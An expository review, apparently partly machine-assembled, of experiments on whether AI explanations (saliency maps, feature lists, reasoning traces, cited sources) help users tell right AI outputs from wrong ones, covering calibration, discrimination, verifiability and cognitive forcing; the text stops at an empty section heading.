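# Do Explanations of AI Models Give Users Calibrated Knowledge of AI Risks?

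## What it means for a user to know an AI system's risks

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops ways to show people why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced a particular output. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component that explained its behaviour. Today a bank's credit model, a skin-cancer app and a chatbot may all give reasons for their outputs. The people who read these reasons include lay users and also operators, such as clinicians, who use or oversee an AI system as part of their job. People often hope that the explanations will let both groups know when the system may go wrong.

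Developers also have other motives for explaining their systems. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes: winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions, exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it, improving the model, and helping everyone involved to learn over the long run. Only the third directly concerns an error that a user is about to act on. An explanation can serve the first two purposes well without teaching its reader anything new about risk. So "knowing the risks" needs to be defined separately from trusting a system or feeling that one understands it.

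### The explanations that users meet

An explanation, in the broad sense used here, is anything a system displays with an output that purports to give the reason for the output or show that the output is right.

Some explanations use a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the pixels in an image that most influenced a model's output. For example, an app that scores how likely a photographed mole is to be melanoma might also show the photo with this overlay. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK a panel of this kind, along with a reliability score that was low when the photo was unlike the images the model had learned from.

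A rejected loan applicant is more likely to see a list of influential features, such as income, length of employment and size of the loan, each with a weight. A related type, the counterfactual explanation, names a change that would have reversed the decision. In an example from Martens and colleagues, the applicant learns that an income above 3,000 dollars would have led to approval. Often a second algorithm produces these explanations after the credit model has decided, to account for the decision or justify it, which makes them post-hoc explanations. They describe why the model denied someone credit, which is easy to confuse with why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from proxies that have little to do with the reasons a person is not creditworthy.

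A plant-identification app can show a few labelled photos of similar leaves next to the user's own photo, instead of showing weights. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments that tried this format with leaves and birds.

Chatbots explain their answers in prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 which property two carts share just after they collide and stick together. The model chose velocity and, when prompted again, wrote a paragraph on how objects in such a collision move off together. Velocity was correct, but the second prompt would have produced a justification for a wrong answer too.

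Newer language models also generate a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before they answer. Someone who asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 might see a few lines of Euclid's algorithm before the answer, 21. How much of this text reaches users has changed. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking in its Claude models, it displayed the raw trace and put "Trust" first among the benefits. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current documentation for developers, they now never receive the raw trace but can request a summary written by a separate model, and the newest models return no thinking text by default. OpenAI also edited its summaries. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, a company representative described this step as simplifying overcomplicated passages, removing unsafe ones and translating the result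 into the user's language.

Full traces are also hard to read. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reveal them, but Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, calls them long and confusing. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) had the same complaint and struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the text went back to correct itself.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, leave a record of their actions and often a final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which an interface for finding errors in these records raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. None of these formats guarantees a faithful explanation, meaning one that correctly describes what caused the output.

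### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. They measure reliance by what the person does with an output, especially whether they accept it.

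Users can err through overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output, or underreliance, which means rejecting a correct one. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

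Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. An operator may trust a system and have no time to switch it on, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. More trust also isn't better in itself. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people looked for information with a chatbot's help. Those who trusted chatbots more did better on questions where the chatbot's first answer was right and worse on questions where it was wrong. A questionnaire that records a rise in trust cannot show whether users will do better or worse overall, because that depends on how often the system errs.

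People may not hold a separate opinion for each question researchers ask. Ventura and colleagues had participants rate, for each case, their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely quality. Participants could hardly tell the three apart, so a trust score may well reflect one general impression of the system.

### Calibration and discrimination

The usual remedy for blind trust is calibrated trust. This is less demanding than it sounds, because a user is calibrated whenever the share of outputs they expect to be right matches the share that is right.

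Take a system that is right on 80 of 100 outputs, and two users, Ana and Ben. Both put its accuracy at 80%, and both accept 80 outputs and reject 20. On average, then, both are perfectly calibrated. They differ in which outputs they accept. Discrimination is the share of right outputs a user accepts minus the share of wrong outputs the user accepts:

| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Discrimination | Wrong among the 80 accepted |
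|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 0 points | 20% |
| Ben | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 50 points | 10% |

Ana did no better than if she had accepted each output at random with an 80% probability. Of the outputs she accepted, 20% were wrong, the same share as among all 100, so her selection didn't lower the error rate, and she rejected 16 correct outputs. Ben, by contrast, knows something about where the errors are.

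*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls the measure in the last column false trust, defined as the share of the answers a user judged correct that are wrong. The measure is useful when read alongside the system's error rate, because a user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will show false trust equal to that rate.

A model's own confidence can also be calibrated without showing which of its answers are wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) imagine a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and gets 60% of them right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. They also simulate a model that errs on 25% of questions and whose confidence scores are well calibrated but only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. To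 reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model has to withhold 52% of its right ones. A user who had only those scores would face the same tradeoff between avoiding errors and losing right answers.

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones when they have only its explanations to go on. Each participant read answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. The estimates were scored by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence, which the participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models are now several generations old, so these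 numbers are out of date, but the method still applies.

For a yes-or-no judgement, with ties counting half, the AUC is one half plus half the discrimination, so Ana scores 0.5 and Ben 0.75. The participants' 0.59 to 0.60 would correspond to a discrimination of about 18 to 20 points. The models therefore held a signal roughly as good as Ben's, but their explanations did not convey most of it to the participants.

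Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the distinction into a way of splitting up a user's losses. They begin with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation, and who picks whichever answer has the better expected payoff. Call that payoff $R$. Next they force the ideal decision-maker to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participant did, which gives $R_m$. The participant's actual payoff is $B$. The two losses are then

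- reliance loss, $(R - R_m)/\Delta$, from following the AI too often or too seldom;
- discrimination loss, $(R_m - B)/\Delta$, from following it on the wrong cases.

Here $\Delta$ is the largest possible gain from combining the person's and the AI's answers case by case, compared with always following the better of the two. Ana and Ben accept equally often, so any difference in their results is due to discrimination.

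Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues with law-school admission questions. Explanations had brought no measurable improvement in that experiment, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. The participants did over-rely, but nearly all of their loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. The ideal is generous because it treats the experiment's data as the full truth about each case, but a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusion. If this holds more widely, much of the effort to get people to trust AI the right amount has addressed the smaller problem.

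### The parts of risk knowledge

Even Ben may know little about the system's risks. His score shows that he can tell many bad outputs from good ones, but he could get the same score with no idea what the bad ones might lead to. Knowledge of a system's risks has five parts: what can go wrong, in which cases, how often, how badly, and what to do about it.

For the mole app, a user with all five would know that it can score a melanoma as harmless. They would know that blur, rotation or a change in brightness can change the score a lot even though the mole is the same, a weakness that Ventura and colleagues disclosed to one group of their participants. They would know roughly how many melanomas in a hundred the app misses, and that a miss can delay treatment for a dangerous cancer, while a false alarm mostly means an extra visit to the doctor. And they would see a doctor about a changing mole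 whatever the app's score. The panel in the experiment covers only some of this. Its reliability score relates to which cases are doubtful, and the saliency map might offer a clue to someone who knows what a melanoma looks like, but neither covers the severity of an error or what the user should do next.

When a harm is rare, whether users accept individual answers is a poor test of whether they know the risk. Suppose one output in 1,000 is dangerous. A participant who judges 15 randomly chosen outputs, the number in Ventura and colleagues' study, has a 1.5% chance of seeing a dangerous one. With the 40 questions that Steyvers and colleagues used, the chance is about 4%. Experimenters can include bad cases deliberately, as Ventura and colleagues did by putting a confident error in each set of 15. But a participant who learns from an experiment where the harm appears once in every 15 cases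 will overestimate how often it occurs.

A second problem is that the scoring ignores how serious a mistake is. Each wrong output that Ben accepts lowers his discrimination score by 5 points, whether it is a misspelt name or a missed cancer. If seven of his eight mistakes are trivial and the eighth is fatal, he still scores 50. A payoff-based method could give the fatal mistake its proper weight. The framework of Guo and colleagues allows for this, but their own illustration pays half a dollar for every correct decision and so weights all mistakes equally.

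Some harms do not appear in any single output. A radiologist may accept every right suggestion from an AI system and reject every wrong one for three years, yet end up worse at reading scans on her own than she was at the start. She might not find this out until the system is down. An hour-long experiment cannot detect this loss of skill, and neither can a longer one that only counts accepted answers.

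### What the experiments measure

The 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis shows roughly how far research on reliance is from measuring all this. They searched two databases for work published since 2018, got 729 results, and kept the 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. The table lists some of the measures they counted. The last column is a judgement about which part of risk knowledge each measure could reveal.

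| Measure | Studies (of 22) | What it records | Part of risk knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 | How many final decisions are right | None directly |
| Overreliance | 13 | Following wrong advice | In which cases, partly |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | Giving up a wrong first answer for right advice | In which cases, partly |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | Keeping a right first answer against wrong advice | In which cases, partly |
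| Underreliance | 8 | Rejecting right advice | In which cases, partly |
| Agreement | 8 | How often the user and the AI agree | None |
| Confidence | 8 | How sure users are of their own decision | None |
| Understanding | 4 | How well users feel they grasp the AI or its advice | None directly |

The two "relative" measures are the most informative of these. In a task with two options, adding them and subtracting 1 gives the user's discrimination on cases where the user and AI initially disagreed. Nine of the studies report both measures, so the data for the Ana-and-Ben comparison often exist, though they cover one of the five parts. None of the measures that Raees and Papangelis define tests whether participants can name a way the system fails, estimate how often it does, rank failures by severity, or say what they would do next. Raees and Papangelis note that studies rarely measure loss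 of skill and mostly cover one-off interactions.

Results with the same name aren't always comparable, either. Suppose a user's first answer is wrong, the AI's advice is also wrong, and the final answer stays wrong. One scoring tradition counts this as overreliance, and another leaves it out because the AI changed nothing. The formula for overreliance in the review's appendix counts only right first answers that users changed to wrong ones because of the AI, which is narrower than everyday usage.

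The studies are also narrow. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, and seven used a simulated AI system. Most of the measures assume that an output is either right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects it, which suits a mole score much better than a page of advice from a chatbot. The review lists explanations that show similar cases or influential features among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Those that helped include cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they rely on the AI.

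The review's count is limited to research on reliance and leaves out most work on risk communication. The review only included studies with a behavioural measure of reliance, so it would have excluded a study that tested people's knowledge of a system's failures but didn't record which of its outputs they accepted.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about how users could gain this knowledge and whether explanations help. On the most hopeful view, explanations help when users can verify the answer with little effort. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) adopts this condition from earlier experiments. Sceptics hold that explanations persuade more than they inform, and they can cite *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, where reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations led people to judge more answers correct. Another view, from risk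 communication, is that any message about risk should start from users' mental models of how a system behaves and what makes it fail. Others would show users directly where and how often the system fails. Guo and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that explanations should convey how an AI's recommendations relate to the truth.

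## The view that explanations help when users can check them

The hopeful view of explanations is that they protect people from wrong outputs when they make those outputs easy to check, and that most experiments with disappointing results used explanations that did not. This view generalises from cases like a reasoning trace that uses Euclid's algorithm to show that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Its steps are that 1071 is twice 462 plus 147, 462 is three times 147 plus 21, and 147 is exactly seven times 21. A user who doubts the answer can check each step in a few seconds with a calculator, and it doesn't matter whether the model really reached its answer this way.

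### The costs and benefits of checking

People may accept wrong advice because they have decided that checking isn't worth the trouble, not because they are gullible. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) developed this idea using behavioural economics in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A user can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task, either by doing it alone or by checking the answer with the help of an explanation. Engaging takes time and mental effort but leads to fewer mistakes. Users weigh these options, often without noticing, and choose whichever seems more worthwhile.

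An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided. Higher stakes should also reduce overreliance, because users lose more from a mistake.

This view would explain many earlier failures. In one experiment, the explanation of an answer to a reading-comprehension question took about as much effort to understand as the passage. In another, people estimated the nutritional content of a photographed meal, and they had to estimate the content of each ingredient to check the AI's explanation. Explanations also have little room to improve performance on very easy tasks, since people can do those without help.

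### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this view in five studies, in which 731 online participants solved mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the named exit. Others also saw a path to it, either highlighted in the maze or written as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

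The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance. The estimates are on the statistical model's own scale, not in percentage points. If an interval includes zero, the data do not establish a difference.

| Comparison | Maze | Estimated fall in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of answer only | 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path instead of answer only | 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
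| Highlighted path instead of answer only | 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written moves | 25 × 25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path instead of written moves | 50 × 50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted path clearly helped only in the largest mazes, which take the most work to solve unaided. Written moves did no better than the answer alone in mazes of any size. In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the answer, or earn less and also get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written moves. So people seem to value explanations more when they save more effort.

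One exploratory version of the explanation turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. But a system that can detect that its path has crossed a wall has enough information to identify its answer as wrong and withhold it. Even the ordinary highlights allowed a perfect test of the answer, because the path crossed a wall in every wrong case and in no right one. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose such ideal explanations deliberately and acknowledge that real systems don't supply them. The maze experiments show that people will use a perfect test if it takes little enough effort.

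They also chose mazes only after trying another task. They had preregistered two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the explanation highlighted the answer in the text, and stopped both early because no large effect appeared. They attributed this to the text being easy to skim, even in the hard version, which had five paragraphs. In that version, at least 7 of 17 participants without explanations in one study, and 17 of 57 in the other, reported skimming, scanning or searching. The diagnosis is plausible, but one could offer it after almost any null result.

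In a 2024 experiment at LMU Munich, Butz and colleagues gave 200 people decisions of varying difficulty with feature-based explanations. The explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions, but the effect vanished as difficulty rose. In the maze tasks, by contrast, the benefit grew with difficulty. The cost-benefit account can explain both results if a list of features gets harder to check as the decision gets harder, while a highlighted path stays fairly easy to follow. But researchers need to measure how hard the explanations are to check before they run the experiment, or the account will fit any result. The credits method is one way to do this.

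### Verification as the test of an explanation

Fok and Weld (2023) make a stronger claim in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that, for a single decision, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They judge usefulness by complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. This demanding standard is justified because, when an AI is much more accurate than its users, any explanation that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if they have learned nothing about when it errs.

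Their argument draws on the theory of computation, where some problems are slow to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. Finding out whether a large network can be coloured with three colours, so that no two linked points share a colour, may take an exhaustive search. But anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once. Similarly, a person can quickly check a maze path that an AI has highlighted. Because the AI does the slow search and the person only has to check the result, the two together can outperform either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

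Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let users check an answer. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader has to read the rest of the review to find out that the reviewer calls the film terrible. Lists of influential features usually have the same limitation as the film-review highlights, since they can be entirely faithful to the model without showing whether the model is right. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone has one decision to make.

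They support the argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. They classify the explanations in 24 of these as not allowing verification. In 21 of the 24, people did not achieve complementary performance, and in the other three they did as well with just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The explanations in the remaining five did allow verification, and all five led to complementary performance. The tasks included trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia and the mazes.

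The split is clean, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known, they describe verifiability as a spectrum, and there are only five positive cases. Another experiment only partly fits this view. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found that feature-based explanations increased overreliance, as one would expect on this view, but that example-based explanations helped people and the AI achieve complementary performance. A similar example doesn't prove that a prediction is right, but it may make a partial check easier, and Fok and Weld allow that a partial check can be enough.

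Even when users can check an AI's answer perfectly, the benefit of catching an error depends on what they can do instead. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, the user knows that the path is wrong but not whether the maze has a solution, so they have to start again. Fok and Weld give the example of two people using an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82% with the AI's help ($0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8$). Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches only 55%. Both spot every error the AI makes, but Blake still gets nearly half the answers wrong because Blake has to solve the problem alone whenever the AI fails.

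Many of the decisions people most want explained cannot be verified when they are made. No explanation can show that a borrower will repay a loan or that a defendant will not reoffend, because the outcome partly depends on events that haven't happened yet. An explanation may still expose a blatant fault, as when a lung-cancer classifier relies on a mark outside the lung. But models often make wrong predictions for plausible reasons and sometimes make correct ones for bad reasons. Vasconcelos concedes in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do.

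### Exam answers that users could not verify

If explanations help by letting users check answers, they should do little for people who can't judge an answer for themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tried to create this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each participant saw answers from DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants earned three dollars, plus 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

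The study had five groups of 25 people, though the published percentages imply that two of them had 24. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it by another model, a one-sided post-hoc explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided one that argued for and against it. The last column below is the difference between the two acceptance rates.

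| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures fit poorly with this conclusion. Readers of the full trace told right answers from wrong ones as well as readers of the two-sided explanation did. Summaries, like two-sided explanations, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

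The two best conditions differ in how readily people accepted answers. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, readers of two-sided explanations would accept about seven fewer of each than readers of traces. That is a good trade if accepting a wrong answer is dangerous and rejecting a right one does little harm. It gets worse as the system improves. If the acceptance rates stayed the same and the system were right 90% of the time, two-sided explanations would prevent less than one wrong acceptance per 100 answers and would lead readers to reject six or seven more right answers than traces would.

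The sample is too small to support strong conclusions. Treating all the judgements as independent gives a 95% interval of about −19 to 19 points for the difference between traces and two-sided explanations, and −5 to 34 points for the advantage of roughly 15 points that each has over the bare answer. An 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 15 points would have required about 80 people per condition. The paper's main text reports no significance tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show that two-sided explanations beat traces, and it doesn't firmly establish that any of the explanations helped.

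The results by familiarity are still suggestive, though these subgroups are even smaller than the full conditions. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Those who said they couldn't solve it judged 46.7% of bare answers correctly and 58.9% of answers with a trace. Those who said they knew the solution did best with the bare answer, at 80.0%, against 63.6% with a trace. The cost-benefit account predicts roughly this pattern, because an explanation saves the most effort for people who would struggle alone. Participants who couldn't solve a problem may still have been able to check some of the steps.

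Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They called one-sided explanations helpful in 83.0% of cases and traces in 56.5%. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). People who can follow a trace easily may feel that they have checked the answer when they have not.

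### Evidence beside the answer

In fact-checking, users can verify a verdict more directly, by reading the documents behind it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants saw the verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group got only a restatement of the verdict and score. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

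The type of explanation made no reliable difference. People given verdict explanations used 76.1% of right verdicts and 39.5% of wrong ones. The rates were 71.4% and 32.1% with uncertainty explanations, and 72.8% and 35.5% with neither. The gap between the two rates, which shows how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, was about 37 to 39 points in all three groups.

These scores are well above those in the exam study, and the evidence is a likely reason. The certainty score can't explain the difference, because the researchers balanced the claims so that high certainty was no more common among right verdicts than wrong ones. The explanations can't account for most of it either, since the control group did just as well. The remaining candidates are the evidence, which participants said they used in 68% of their decisions, and their own knowledge, which they said they used in 20%.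 But every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot measure how much difference it made. The comparison with the exam study is also loose, because "do more research" is an easier choice than declaring an answer wrong.

About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In Warren and colleagues' study, the documents opened inside the task, so checking took one click and no search, which is the kind of change the cost-benefit account supports.

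Explanations did change how people checked. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Some people evidently treated the explanation as a summary and skipped part of the evidence, which did no measurable harm in this experiment. It could do considerable harm if an explanation quoted its evidence selectively, a danger that Warren and colleagues raise.

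### Deciding before seeing the advice

Even an easy check only helps users who make it, and cognitive forcing is meant to get them to do so. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the method comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. In one version for AI, users commit to their own answer before they see the system's.

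In the classic experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it.

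When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with ordinary explanations and 48% of the time with forcing. They chose the right ingredient in 8% and 27% of these cases, respectively. People without any AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered only part of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, at 56% with ordinary explanations and 57% with forcing. These averages imply that people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right, choosing correctly about 67% of the time instead of 72%. Discrimination, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice, would then have risen from about 8 points to about 19. This improvement barely affected overall accuracy because the AI was usually right.

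Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their result doesn't specifically support having people decide first. When the AI was wrong on the full task, which included choosing a replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants also did better on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted less, which is a problem for a company that wants people to keep using its product.

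A larger test of deciding first had the opposite result. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) had 300 people predict from grades and background data whether university students would graduate or drop out. The simulated AI was wrong on 4 of the 15 cases. Half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the other half made their own prediction first and could then change it. Some in each half also saw an explanation, which listed the three features that best supported the AI's prediction. Deciding first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by nearly 60%, with or without explanations. Participants' final accuracy was 73%, the same as the AI's.

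The order also changed how explanations affected trust. Among people who saw explanations, reported trust averaged 3.34 out of 5 if they had decided first and 3.09 if they had not. Without explanations, the order made little difference (3.20 and 3.25). A researcher who tested only one order could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of explanations.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's view. The result depends on only four wrong cases, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. Still, it is reason enough not to treat a first decision as a safe default.

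The two experiments may have had different results because people could check the AI's answer in only one of them. In the meal task, the AI's mistakes came from overlooking an ingredient, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could compare the list with the photograph and see what was missing. In the dropout task, people couldn't check the prediction in this way, because a student's grades don't settle whether the student will graduate. Thinking more made their own opinions firmer but didn't help them test the AI's. The results in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* are consistent with this explanation. In its two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, and they could check the AI's suggestions themselves. Partial explanations, which left people to do some of the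 work, reduced overreliance in both studies.

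## The view that explanations persuade more than they inform

A highlighted maze path or a list of recognised ingredients gives people a way to test an AI's answer, but many explanations do not. Sceptics argue that an explanation people can't use as a test works as an argument for the answer, making them more willing to accept it whether it is right or wrong and doing little to help them tell which.

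Experiments can test this view. An explanation that only persuades should raise users' acceptance of right and wrong outputs by about the same amount, leaving their ability to tell the two apart unchanged. An explanation that informs should widen the gap between how often users accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

Researchers have suggested several reasons why explanations might persuade people. People may take long or fluent text as a sign of competence. Being given reasons may reassure them, whatever the reasons are. They may feel that they understand the system better than they do, or come to see the decision as the machine's responsibility.

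*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) provides the best-known early evidence for this view. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team, so people could do better by agreeing with it more often. Bansal and colleagues instead used an AI about as accurate as its users, on three datasets. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

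### The presence of reasons

Chatbots give reasons by default, so Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what happens when the reasons are missing. They had 308 US adults answer eight factual questions, with two possible answers each, using a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, which participants did not know. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct. The discrimination figures below are derived from their results.

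| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Two of the discrimination scores are negative, meaning that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Kim and colleagues took facts from children's books of surprising trivia and kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

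Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The first two rows only partly support this. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6, so users got better at telling them apart. The researchers did not test the 4.6-point rise on its own, and it could be due to chance. With sources, an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers more (8.7 points) than with right ones (6.5).

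Averaged over both cases, explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 points and with wrong answers by about 7. If we treat all the judgements as independent, the 95% interval for the change in discrimination is about −5 to 9 points. This fits the sceptical view but is also compatible with a modest benefit.

The participants' ratings support the sceptics more clearly. People rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Without sources, adding an explanation raised the average from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so wrong answers seemed about as well justified as right ones. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71.4% to 28.2% when the answer was right and from 65.3% to 27.6% when it was wrong. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta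 when it gave no explanation, so they treated the lack of reasons as a warning sign.

People paid some attention to the content of the explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Contradictions therefore reduced overreliance, but people still accepted most of these wrong answers. This comparison rests on three questions, and the researchers did not control which explanations had contradictions.

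Sources were the only addition that clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They improved discrimination by about 16 points when there was no explanation and by about 8 when there was one. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source. When the answer shown was wrong, people reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked a source, 24.2% if they did not, and 19.5% if there were no sources to click. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference between those who clicked and those who did not may be because more careful participants were more likely to click.

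Sources can persuade too. Some participants wrote that Theta's answers seemed more credible just because it cited something. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened them had a good chance of finding the truth. A chatbot that cites irrelevant pages might gain the same credibility without helping its users find the truth.

### Length as a sign of competence

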